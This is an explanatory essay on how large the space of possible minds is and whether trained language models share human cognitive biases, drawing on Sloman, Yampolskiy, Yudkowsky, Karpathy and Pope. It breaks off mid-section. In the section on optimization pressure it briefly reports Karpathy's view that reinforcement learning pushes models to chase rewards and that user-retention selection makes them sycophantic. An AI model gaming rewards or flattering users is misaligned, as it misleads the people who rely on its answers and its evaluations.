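# The space of possible minds, and whether learned systems inherit human biases

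## Minds, designs and two meanings of bias

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine that learns to think will think as people do, errors included. Part of the disagreement is about how many other ways of thinking there are, and whether that number matters. The space of possible minds, or design space, is the set of all possible designs for a mind, whether or not anyone could build them. Human minds are a small group within it.

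In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive robotics researcher, credits the title phrase to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Shanahan's space includes the biological minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that anyone might build. He defines an agent as something that takes in sensory input, decides how to act on it, and acts. He calls an agent intelligent if it can solve problems and reach its goals across many different environments, including kinds it has never encountered. This definition of intelligence depends only on performance, so an agent could meet it without human feelings, senses or mistakes.

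### The parts of a design

Two minds can share one part of their design and differ in the rest. A system's architecture is its fixed structure. The learning process turns data or experience into a trained system, and the learned content is what the system retains afterwards. The decision procedure is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Identical twins who grow up one in Lima and the other in Tokyo start with much the same architecture and learning process but end up speaking different languages because their data differed.

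Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have the same parts. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of connected units in which each connection has a strength, called its weight. Most current models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the task. The model acquires its knowledge in training rather than from programmers writing it in by hand. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely.

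The first and largest stage is pretraining. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, the algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and corrects the weights, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet at acting as an assistant. Fine-tuning then adjusts its behavior, often with a smaller set of examples of the answers developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training process rewards some and penalizes others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Some developers also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher".

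In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such process, including the data. Their larger model has 32 billion weights. It was first pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then trained in shorter stages on selected material, such as mathematics and code, and on long documents. On a cluster of 1,024 specialized chips, these stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more. The team had already included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of the base model's training, so the stages overlapped in content. From the base models they made one version that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly. Systems with the same architecture and the same pretraining can therefore differ in how they get from a question to a reply.

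Commercial developers reveal less, but what they describe is similar. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, which includes prose in many languages, software code, synthetic text and the preference data from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's listed sources for GPT-5.5 include the public internet, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. People therefore shape these systems both by writing the text and by judging the answers.

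### Heuristics and cognitive biases

A heuristic is a shortcut that gives a good enough answer with little effort. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) introduced the idea in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, because the more distant objects in any given scene look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility, when contours are blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days.

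A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm, such as logic or probability theory. The direction of these errors is predictable, which distinguishes them from noise.

In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate various percentages, among them the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate of the African share was 25 percent in the group whose wheel gave 10 and 45 percent in the group whose wheel gave 65. Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

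The norm here is that a random number should make no difference to the estimate, because it carries no information about the United Nations. The comparison between groups reveals the error, since only the wheel's result differed systematically between them. One person's answer could not have revealed it, because a guess of 25 or 45 might be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman called the effect anchoring. They proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust away from it, but typically stop too soon.

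The starting point can also come from a person's own partial calculation. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students who multiply the first few terms from the left and then extrapolate start from a higher anchor in the descending version, but they don't extrapolate far enough in either version.

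Tversky and Kahneman considered heuristics quite useful in general, and attributed the errors to the heuristics themselves rather than to wishful thinking. A later view, resource rationality, holds that heuristics and biases are the best use of limited time and computation. If so, a machine with limited time and computation might develop similar shortcuts, though its limits may differ from people's.

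### What every learner needs

Inductive bias, the other meaning, is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the data equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, explains it with an urn of ten balls, some red and some white, drawn without replacement. If the first three balls are red, how likely is the fourth to be red?

| What the learner assumed at the start | Chance of red before any draw | Chance of red after three reds |
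|---|---|---|
| The urn holds five red and five white balls | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| One unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, governed the color of every ball | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Each ball had a 1/4 chance of being red, independently of the rest | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All of these learners see the same balls and calculate correctly. One comes to expect red less, another expects it more, and a learner who starts from the independent 1/4 chance learns nothing from the draws. The evidence cannot settle which of them generalizes correctly, because they differ in the rule they use to interpret evidence. Yudkowsky also cites Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, which defines an algorithm's inductive bias as the assumptions that must be added to the data for the algorithm's outputs to follow logically. A learner with no such assumptions cannot generalize beyond what it has seen.

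Whether an inductive bias helps depends on the world. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths generated sets of ten points from a quadratic curve, added random noise, and had three algorithms fit each set. The algorithm that could only draw straight lines missed the curve in the same way each time. One that could draw any eighth-degree polynomial came close to the true curve on average, but its individual fits varied widely because it was flexible enough to fit the noise. The algorithm restricted to quadratics did best because the true curve happened to be quadratic.

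Statisticians write the expected squared error of such a learner, at a given point x, as a sum:

expected error = σ² + (f(x) − E[h(x)])² + E[(h(x) − E[h(x)])²]

Here f(x) is the true value, h(x) is the learner's prediction, E is the average over the data sets the learner might have received, and σ² is the noise that no learner can remove. The last term, the variance, measures how much the predictions vary from one data set to another. The middle term is the square of the statistical bias, which is different from inductive bias. As Griffiths points out, statistical bias depends on the truth. An algorithm that always draws straight lines has no statistical bias if the true function is a straight line and a great deal if it is not. Its inductive bias, the preference for lines, is the same in both cases.

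Inductive bias is harder to find in a neural network than in a line-fitter. It comes from the architecture, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the measure of error that the algorithm is meant to reduce. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) notes that designers introduce some inductive biases on purpose and others unintentionally, and that researchers may not understand all of them well.

### How the swap goes wrong

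Every learner must have inductive biases, but it doesn't follow that every learner must have cognitive biases such as anchoring, because "bias" means something different in each case. For example, a program that fits straight lines has a very strong inductive bias, but seeing an irrelevant number, such as one spun on a wheel of fortune, would not change its estimates.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, define a bias as the violation of some relevant standard of symmetry, which helps to separate the two meanings. On their reading, the proof that learners need bias shows that any learner has to treat some data points or theories unequally. A cognitive bias breaks a different symmetry, between how a system reasons and how an ideal reasoner would. A system can have the first kind of bias without the second. The learners with the urn, for example, favor some sequences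 of colors over others while following probability theory exactly.

A machine free of every human cognitive bias would still have to generalize in some particular way, and it could be confidently wrong wherever the world didn't match its assumptions. Swapping the two meanings of bias can therefore also mislead in the opposite direction, because someone who thinks of biases as flaws may suppose that the ideal machine would have none, or that a machine without human biases must be neutral. Yudkowsky was responding to readers who had confused the two kinds of bias when he warned that they are alike only in name.

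The same disposition can be both a cognitive bias and an inductive bias. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, propose that engineers build human cognitive biases into learning algorithms to serve as inductive biases. They expect this to help where data are scarce and conditions keep changing, but presume it offers no gain for systems with closed problems, nearly unlimited computation and few surprises. Their arguments are tentative, and they present no working system. Their proposal makes sense only if some learners don't already have human biases.

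So anyone who expects machines to share human biases needs a further premise about which feature of the machine would produce the human error. That feature could be, for example, limited computation or training on text by people who make the error. The premise may also hold for some errors but not others. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) counts more than 190 kinds of cognitive bias on Wikipedia's list, and a machine might well anchor as people do without having most of the others.

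### Three questions

Writers on this subject often treat three questions as one. The first is how many minds are logically possible. This covers the whole design space, which includes any design that would meet Shanahan's standard of intelligence, even if no process would ever find it. The second is which of these minds evolution or engineering could produce in practice. Those minds form the reachable region, and its extent depends on methods, costs and available data. The third is how closely the minds in the reachable region resemble human ones, which can't be answered without specifying in what respect. For example, a machine could share people's knowledge without their errors, or make the same errors through a different process.

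Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Griffiths's curves illustrate why on a small scale. The eighth-degree polynomials include every quadratic and a vast number of other curves, and with ten data points that extra freedom leads to a noticeably worse choice of curve. With a hundred points, the set of possible curves was just as large, but the data were enough to determine the curve, so it made little difference which of the two sets an algorithm chose from. A small reachable region also need not be a human one, since it could lie some distance from every mind evolution has produced.

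The size of a space can mean the number of coordinates used to describe its points, or the number of independent directions in which those points vary, called the intrinsic dimension. A wire coiled through a room takes three coordinates to describe, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a bead on it can only move along the wire. A trained network takes billions of numbers to write down, but that count doesn't determine how many independent directions separate the networks people actually train.

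The main positions address different questions. Sloman and Yudkowsky stress how large and varied the design space is, and Yudkowsky warns against expecting an arbitrary mind in it to resemble a human one. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that the minds people can build lie in a small region of that space. Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and the brain, argues that a system that learns much as people do is likely to share human biases. Yudkowsky could be right about the whole space and Pope about the minds people can build, but Cannell's claim about biases would still be open.

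## The case that the space of possible minds is vast

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), Sloman argued that researchers should map the similarities and differences between systems instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He also rejected a smooth scale. He thought the space has many discontinuities, where one kind of mind differs from the next by a whole capacity and not just by degree.

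In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) describes Sloman's two-level plan, in which researchers would survey what different minds can do and then look for explanations in the virtual machines behind those abilities. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as running software, such as an operating system. Identical hardware can run completely different virtual machines, so knowing what a mind is made of isn't enough to determine what kind of mind it is.

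Software also shows why the space might have gaps. A program either can revise a plan while carrying it out or can't, and adding that ability takes new instructions, which can only be added whole.

Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties that Sloman used to divide up the space of possible minds. Some concern structure, such as whether a system works serially or in parallel. Others concern goals, such as whether a system can postpone one or has "meta-motives", which are motives about its own motives, like a wish to care less about money. Ten independent yes-or-no properties would give 1,024 kinds of mind, but Sloman's properties aren't all independent, since a system without motives can't have meta-motives.

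Sloman's later work on consciousness shows what he hoped to gain from mapping the space of possible minds. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he points out that whether a machine is self-aware depends on the definition. On a loose definition, nearly every program is, because even checking whether two stored values match uses information about the program's own state. On a stricter one, a system needs parts that observe the rest of it while it works, describe what it is doing in general terms (for example, that it is stuck on a hard problem), and keep the descriptions for later comparison. Many programs meet only the loose definition. Someone who knows a program's design can tell which definitions it meets, and calling it "self-aware" adds no information.

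In the same paper, Sloman says the space of artificial designs is even larger than the space of biological ones because it is "less constrained". Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful more or less at once, and each change has to build on what the organism already has. An engineer can make ten parts that are useless until all ten are in place, or discard the design and start again.

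### Minds as programs

Sloman gave no number for the size of the space. Yampolskiy tries to, by treating minds as software. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, and minds are wholly physical, then software could in principle simulate any human or animal mind accurately.
2. Such simulations are programs, just as artificial minds are. So every mind corresponds to a program that shows intelligence when a suitable machine runs it in a suitable environment.
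3. Every program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, which one can read as a whole number.
4. So the minds correspond to some of the whole numbers. They are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out.
5. Take a mind whose favorite number is N and copy it, changing the favorite number to N + 1. The copy knows something different, so it is a different mind. One can repeat this forever, so there are infinitely many minds.

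Most of the controversy is about the move from mind to program. Materialism alone doesn't justify it, because someone could believe that brains are entirely physical and still deny that a simulated brain has a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Yampolskiy also relies on computationalism, the view that a mind is a computation that could run on neurons or on silicon. And he has to assume that a digital approximation is good enough, because voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain appear to vary continuously, while a program stores them to a limited number of digits. If every tiny physical difference made a different mind, minds could outnumber the whole numbers and step 4 would fail.

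These assumptions are less demanding for intelligence than for consciousness, because a simulation that solved the problems a brain solves would meet Shanahan's definition of intelligence whether or not it felt anything.

A string of bits does nothing by itself. Yampolskiy grants this and supplies a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The environment can be virtual too. But which program a string encodes depends on the machine that reads it. Yampolskiy adds that one design with the same body and knowledge may amount to several minds under different conditions, as when a person is drunk or badly short of sleep. Minds and numbers therefore match less neatly than the argument implies.

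Yampolskiy describes a procedure for listing all minds that goes through the whole numbers in turn, checks whether each one encodes a mind, and keeps those that do. But Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, implies that no program can decide for every other program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem presumably applies to intelligence, so no program could make this check correctly for every number. To get around this, Yampolskiy puts a time limit on the check, but the list will then miss any mind that needs longer to show its intelligence. A machine can certainly list all programs, including the minds, but the list would not show which programs are minds.

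The proof in step 5 that there are infinitely many minds is sound, but it counts minds as different even when the difference is trivial. By this count, a woman who changes her favorite number from 7 to 8 becomes a new mind, and Yampolskiy himself remarks that, taken to its extreme, the idea makes a new mind of anyone who learns anything. His second proof concerns designs instead of knowledge. Adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a mind's computation gives a new design, a delay of two nanoseconds gives another, and so on without end. All of these designs solve every problem in the same way and differ only in speed. The proofs establish that the number of minds has no upper limit, but not whether the minds differ in ways anyone would care about.

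Yampolskiy also concludes that people could never fully understand some minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and the infinite list of minds has no largest member, so some minds must have far more states than a person could represent.

### A trillion bits

An infinite total is hard to compare with anything. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered only minds whose specifications fit in a trillion bits.

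Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 strings of one bit, 4 strings of two bits, and 2ⁿ strings of n bits. (Adding in all the shorter strings only about doubles the total.) To find how many decimal digits the number has, multiply n by the logarithm of 2:

digits in 2ⁿ ≈ n × log₁₀ 2 ≈ n × 0.30103

For a trillion bits this comes to about 301 billion digits, which would fill about 100 million pages at 3,000 digits to a page. For comparison, Yampolskiy puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion, a number with twelve digits.

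Yudkowsky's cap of a trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which is not extravagant. The weights of the larger Olmo 3 model, at 16 bits each, take up 512 billion bits, about half the cap.

However, the calculation counts strings. Many strings do nothing sensible when a machine runs them, and an enormous number of the rest can produce the same mind. Suppose that 100 billion bits are enough to specify a particular mind, and that the machine ignores whatever comes after them. The other 900 billion bits can then be anything, so the number of strings that run this one mind is 2 to the power of 900 billion, which has about 271 billion digits. Programmers can also reorder steps or store the same facts in a different place without changing what a program does.

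The number of distinct minds depends on when two programs count as the same mind. In his favorite-number argument, Yampolskiy treats any difference in knowledge as enough to make two minds distinct. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that two minds understand each other if they give similar outputs for the same inputs, and that two minds that could predict each other perfectly would be identical. By that standard, the minds that differ only by a few nanoseconds of delay look more like one mind than many.

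Even if we count minds that behave identically as one, the number can still be very large. A list of a thousand yes-or-no questions allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of answers, a number with 302 digits. But coin flips could produce any of those patterns, and nobody knows how many would come from something intelligent. So the count gives an upper bound on the number of minds of a certain size, but no lower bound on the number that differ in interesting ways.

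Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, avoids part of this difficulty by counting design choices instead of bits. A design choice is supposed to make a difference to the mind, while a stray bit may make none. By the entry's reasoning, if a mind's designer faces at least a billion two-way choices, there are at least 2 to the power of a billion designs, a number with about 301 million digits. This calculation works only if the choices can be combined freely, but Sloman's motives about motives show that some choices are available only after others. Even if 99 percent of the choices were forced, the remaining ten million would still give a number with about three million digits.

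### The human dot

Yudkowsky's best-known contribution is an imagined map of mind design space on which all human beings fit inside a tiny dot. The region around the dot contains minds that are smarter than people but still recognizably people, and the next region contains whatever such minds might grow into. All other minds lie beyond these regions, including artificial ones too strange to belong to either group. The whole map sits inside a larger space of optimization processes, which steer things toward some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection belongs in that larger space but outside the map, because it produces eyes and wings without having a mind.

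Yudkowsky argues that human minds fit in a dot in the space of possible minds, however different people seem to one another, because humans reproduce sexually. A complicated organ or mental faculty depends on many genes that work together, and sex reshuffles the genes in every generation. Suppose that a faculty needed ten genes, and that half the population carried each one, independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. The faculty would hardly ever appear complete, so selection would have little chance to favor it. Complex machinery can build up only when nearly everyone already has the parts it depends on. People can therefore differ a lot in height, temperament, or how well a faculty works, but very little in which faculties they have.

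No comparable constraint keeps artificial designs alike. Yudkowsky illustrated this with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that helps to power cells and has stayed essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. A person and a petunia both have it because they share ancestors. Yudkowsky concluded that two AI designs, which need not share any ancestor, might be less alike than a person and a petunia. The example is weaker than it seems as an argument about minds, because a shared component shows little about how similar two whole systems are. A chapel and a parking garage can be built of the same bricks. The argument from reproduction doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns the machinery of the mind itself.

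If this is right, the term "artificial intelligence" covers every possible mind design except the small cluster of human ones, which makes it about as informative as a word for all animals except ducks. Arbital warns against picturing AIs as a strange tribe whose customs a visitor could learn. For most questions about what AIs will want or what mistakes they will make, the answer depends on the design.

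Yudkowsky used this to derive a rule for making claims about minds. A single design that lacks property P makes "all minds have property P" false, while a single design that has it makes "some mind has property P" true. As the number of designs grows, the first kind of claim becomes more likely to be false and the second more likely to be true. For example, if each of ten million designs had an independent one-in-a-million chance of lacking P, the chance that all of them had it would be about one in 22,000. The number of designs considered here is far larger than ten million, with hundreds of billions of digits.

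Real designs aren't independent draws, so the calculation illustrates the rule without proving it. Some universal claims also hold no matter how many designs there are. Rice's theorem, for example, applies to every program because it follows from what a program is. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that the space contains a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property one might name. He was objecting to universal claims that people reach by imagining what they would do in the machine's place and taking the answer for a fact about minds in general. He also objected to defending such a claim by saying that anything that behaves differently isn't really a mind.

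Under the rule, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that every general intelligence has a particular cognitive bias, such as anchoring on irrelevant numbers. They need an argument that covers all possible general intelligences, because a single possible exception would refute the claim, even if nobody has built it. Yampolskiy does argue that every physical mind has limited computation and so has to rely on "good enough" simplifications for most real problems, but he doesn't say that they must be the ones humans use.

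The rule doesn't cover what most minds are like. Arbital's entry says that people may still reason about most minds, and that if a property is common and unwelcome, the size of the space gives some hope of finding an unusual design without it. But "most" depends on how one weights the designs, and counting strings doesn't provide the weights, either for the whole space or for the small region Pope has in mind.

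### Maps with empty regions

Mapping the possible minds, unlike counting them, requires deciding what makes two minds similar. Yampolskiy collects several attempts, which have little in common. Ivan Havel gives every conceivable ability its own axis, so each intelligence is a point in a space with many dimensions. Ben Goertzel sorts minds mainly by whether they have one body, several, a changing number, or none in the usual sense. J. Storrs Hall sorts them by how they compare with people, and includes a class of "allohuman" minds that are as capable as humans but in different areas. The science writer Philip Ball, in the synopsis of a 2026 talk, argues against making the human mind the standard for all others, which is what Hall's scheme does.

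In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) start from systems that exist. They treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, so even a single cell has a little of it. They place cells, animals, machines and combinations of these along a few dimensions in three charts, which biologists call morphospaces, and look at which parts are empty.

| Chart | Axes | Some of the systems on it | Largely empty region |
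|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition without neurons | Spatial complexity, computational complexity, developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime molds, organoids (lab-grown tissues that mimic organs), xenobots (small "robots" made of living cells) | Many combinations of the three |
| Cognition with neurons, plus artificial agents | Individual agency, complexity of interactions between agents, computational complexity | Insect colonies, bird flocks, humans, robots | High computational complexity with moderate or high agency, apart from humans |
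| Humans coupled with AI | Cognitive complexity of the AI, human feedback control, depth of exchange | The early chatbot ELIZA, companion robots, language models | Rich exchange in language with a complex AI, until language models arrived |

The axes are partly a matter of choice. The table lists the third chart's axes as the paper's text gives them, but the chart's caption lists human cognitive complexity instead of feedback control.

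The slime mold *Physarum* is a good example of how foreign a problem-solver can be. It is a single giant cell with no neurons. When experimenters put food at several places in a maze, it grows a network of tubes that links the food by short paths. Solé and colleagues model the cost of moving fluid through the network as

cost = ½ Σ (L/D) Q²

where the sum runs over the tubes, L is a tube's length, D is how easily fluid passes through it, and Q is the flow. Suppose that two tubes join the same pair of food sources, equally wide but one of them three times as long as the other. The cheapest way to divide the flow sends three-quarters of it through the short tube. The mold reinforces tubes as it grows, which lowers their cost further, and the efficient route wins out. At no stage does the mold represent the maze or compare routes. The solution comes from the growth of the organism together with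 the walls that the experimenters built, which is why the paper classes the arrangement as a hybrid.

On the second chart, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. Agency here means a system's capacity to keep itself in existence through what it does. The formal version begins with viability, V, which measures how far a system is from breaking down. For a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, J(π) is the viability that the system can expect to accumulate over some period. Agency is the sensitivity of J to the policy:

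A = |∂J/∂π|

A mouse's survival depends on its policy, since it soon dies if it stops looking for food, whereas a chess program keeps running even if it loses every game. Solé and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that people can copy, pause and reset artificial systems at no loss to the systems, and set their objectives from outside. Used as a definition of agency, this account favors living things because it makes agency depend on survival. A machine could be very good at pursuing goals in the world and still score low.

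Whether the empty regions support the claim of vastness depends on why they are empty. Solé and colleagues name evolutionary accident, physical constraints and the limits of current engineering as possible reasons. A region that evolution happened not to reach may contain possible minds, but one that physics rules out adds nothing to the size of the design space. They say the empty regions in the chart without neurons represent possible forms that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced, and that laboratories tend to build what their existing methods make easy. They are more cautious about the charts as a whole, because some of the axes depend on one another and some combinations of values may be impossible.

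Their third chart contains the best evidence that a void can exist because nothing has filled it yet, rather than because a law of nature rules it out. The region of rich exchange between people and complex AI systems was nearly empty for most of the history of computing, and language models now occupy it.

The authors also warn that the space is "not metric". They place systems relative to one another, so a bee can have more agency than a chatbot, but not a definite number of times more. The voids therefore have no measurable volume, and the charts can't show whether evolution has explored 1 percent of the possibilities or 50. Different axes would also make the same void look larger or smaller. The authors treat cognition as a matter of degree, but they still end up with clusters and gaps, much as Sloman expected.

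### Optimization pressure

In *The space of minds* (2025), a short post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also argues that the space is large, but he bases his argument on what shaped each kind of mind. He considers all animal intelligence a single point in the space, or at most a little cloud, because one very specific kind of optimization produced it. His dot therefore includes more than Yudkowsky's, since it contains crows and octopuses as well as people.

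Animals, he writes, have a continuous embodied self that must keep itself alive in a dangerous physical world. Natural selection gave them strong drives toward power, status and reproduction, and built-in survival heuristics such as fear, anger and disgust. They devote much of their brainpower to working out who is a friend, who is an enemy and what others are thinking. They are also tuned to explore, which shows up as curiosity and play.

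Language models are shaped by different pressures from those on animals. Most of the training signal comes from imitating human text, and Karpathy regards everything else as an addition to that. Reinforcement learning rewards models for solving set problems, which in his account encourages them to guess what the task is and how to collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the ones that bring people back, which he blames for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter. An animal faces many tasks at once, and failure at any of them can kill it, so evolution pushes toward general competence. He expects language models' abilities to be more uneven, because failing at one task, such as counting the letters in a word, isn't fatal to them.

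He also mentions that transformers differ from brain tissue, that the algorithm that trains them is probably not the one brains use, and that an animal learns throughout its life while a typical language model starts every conversation from the same fixed weights. But he thinks the optimization pressure matters most, because it determines what each kind of mind becomes in the long run.

Karpathy, like Solé and colleagues, finds the main difference between animals and machines in the consequences of failure, though he reaches this view by a different route. Neither measures the difference, and Karpathy's post gives reasons to expect minds to diverge but doesn't test how far they have. His claim is still stronger than that of the counting arguments, which show at most that minds very unlike ours are possible. Karpathy says that engineers have already built one, and he calls language models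 humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence.

He then qualifies this by calling the contact "muddled", because the models still have their roots in animal intelligence through the human writing they are trained on. He had earlier called them ghosts or spirits for this reason. By his own account, most of the training signal comes from imitating that writing, so the largest single pressure on the models pushes them to resemble people, at least in what they write.

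## The case that the minds people can build lie in a small region

Karpathy's qualification, that language models have their roots in human writing, is close to the center of Quintin Pope's argument. In 2023 Pope responded to an interview in which Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope called this picture extremely misleading. He accepted that the design space is enormous, but argued that evolution and engineering can reach very little of it, and that the minds they reach are more like ours than the sphere suggests.

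### Pope's argument

Pope starts by noting that real data with many dimensions hardly ever fills the space available to it. The data gathers on thin curved surfaces called manifolds, which Pope compares to a sparse hairball, with vast gaps between twisted strands. He expects powerful minds to be distributed the same way, both those that arise naturally in universes like ours and those that people could build soon.

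Next, he argues that few learning processes work well. He lists eleven alternatives that researchers had already tried, including networks that edit their own weights, networks that learn to train other networks, and simulated evolution of new architectures. He says most of them don't work very well. The transformer, however, was designed for language but can also handle images, sound and games with almost no changes.

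Pope also argues that the brain and the leading AI systems learn in similar ways. Both rely mainly on self-supervised prediction, in which a learner predicts part of its input from the rest, so nobody has to supply the answers. Both also use a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. Most of the engineers weren't trying to copy the brain, so Pope concludes that they and evolution arrived at the same solution because there aren't many others.

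He then argues, citing two papers, that once the learning process and the data are fixed, the resulting mind can vary little. The choice of data is also narrow, because developers depend on human text, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This makes trained systems more like people than a shared way of learning alone would.

Pope concludes that the buildable minds form a compact region, that they are more human than one would expect, and that they differ from one another more because of their data than because of their architecture or training algorithm. He infers that humans should be spread widely through this region, not clustered in a dot as on Yudkowsky's map, because people lead varied lives and AI systems learn from the writing of a great many of them.

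The step about learning processes is open to doubt. One reader replied that neural networks also worked badly until computers were powerful enough, so some of the failed alternatives may only need more scale. The two searches also weren't fully independent, because artificial neural networks began as a loose imitation of the brain. Pope says that people who were optimistic about them for that reason were right.

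### Thin surfaces and distance

Suppose someone puts a teapot on a turntable and photographs it in black and white, at 100 by 100 pixels. Each photograph is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 10,000 coordinates. With 256 shades of gray, that space contains 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, nearly all of which look like static. But only the turntable's angle changes between photographs, so they lie along a single loop, and their intrinsic dimension is one. If the photographer also raises and lowers the lamp, the intrinsic dimension becomes two. Pope is therefore right that the size of the whole design space is a poor guide to how different two buildable minds will be.

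Low intrinsic dimension doesn't make two points close, though. A wire 2.5 kilometers long can run back and forth through a room five meters long, four wide and two and a half high, in parallel lines about 14 centimeters apart. If the wire is a millimeter thick, it fills about one part in 25,000 of the room. Yet no point in the room is more than about 10 centimeters from the wire, and two points on it can be almost seven meters apart. Pope's hairball has the same property, since its strands can reach anywhere.

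So his first step removes one reason to expect AI systems to be alien, but gives no reason to expect them to be familiar. Any such reason has to come from his claims about learning processes and data.

### Stitching networks together

One of Pope's two papers concerns networks that learned separately. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, which the later parts of the network use to produce an answer. Two networks that learn the same task from the same data usually represent the same input by different numbers. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that much of this difference is only in orientation. They trained one small network on handwritten digits several times, with representations of two numbers so that they could plot them. The digits formed nearly the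 same pattern each time, but turned or flipped.

To cancel the turning, they described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If e(x) is the network's representation of an input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the new description is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space leaves these angles alone, so two networks that differ only in those ways will give x the same description. Similarly, a house's distances from three church towers stay the same whichever way one turns the map.

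The method worked well on two older systems that represent words as lists of numbers and learned from different text. The average similarity between their representations of the same word was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Using the method with 300 anchor words raised it to 0.86.

Moschella and colleagues then joined the front part of one network, the encoder, to the back part of another, the decoder, with no further training. They tested this with four pretrained language networks on sorting questions by type. Networks that used anchors scored about 88 out of 100 with their own parts and 76 with swapped ones. Networks with swapped parts but no anchors scored about 21.

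Images gave a more mixed result. In the table, the decoder always comes from the same vision transformer, ViT-base, and only the encoder changes.

| Encoder joined to the ViT-base decoder | Score on small images, 20 categories | Score on ImageNet, 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, its own encoder | 91.9 | 78.9 |
| ViT-small, a smaller version | 84.3 | 48.3 |
| A hybrid of ViT-base and another design | 81.4 | 44.7 |
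| RexNet, a different architecture | 76.8 | 30.8 |

A score of 30.8 is far above chance with 1,000 categories, so even RexNet and the transformer have something in common. But the swap lowers the score by 48 points. Some of the loss may come from the method, since RexNet's representations contain more numbers than there were anchors, and Moschella and colleagues suspect that the number of anchors matters. Still, the result fits poorly with Pope's claim that architecture makes little difference compared with data.

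Another of their experiments supports him better. They trained about 2,000 networks to classify items in a citation network, varying the number of layers, the training algorithm and other settings, and compared each with one good reference network. The more accurate networks tended to represent the data more like the reference network did, and accuracy and similarity generally rose together during training. A network that does the task well seems to have fewer ways to represent the data.

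However, all 2,000 networks learned from the same data, and the method assumes that networks with similar tasks and data will have similar representations. The team came closest to testing different data when they joined encoders trained on other languages to a classifier trained to tell good product reviews from bad ones in English. With translated reviews as anchors, the score was 83 for Spanish and 66 for Japanese, compared with 90 for English and around 50 for random guessing. But people had written the text in every language, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that learned from something else entirely.

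### Forty directions

The other paper Pope cites, *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021), is about how many independent directions training needs. Pope reports that an ImageNet classifier was trained through 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million. In the 2021 version of the paper, those figures are for an easier task, sorting small images into 100 categories. Training that network's 28.5 million weights through 40 variables gave 70.18 percent accuracy, compared with 68.87 percent for ordinary training. For ImageNet, the team used a different network and 120 variables, and the two methods were almost equal, at 69.72 and 69.79 percent.

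The 40 variables are not 40 of the network's weights. Li and colleagues first trained the whole network in the ordinary way for 100 passes through the data and saved a copy of all its weights after each pass. They then calculated the 40 directions that accounted for most of the variation among these copies. Finally they returned to the original starting weights and trained again, this time allowing movement only along those directions:

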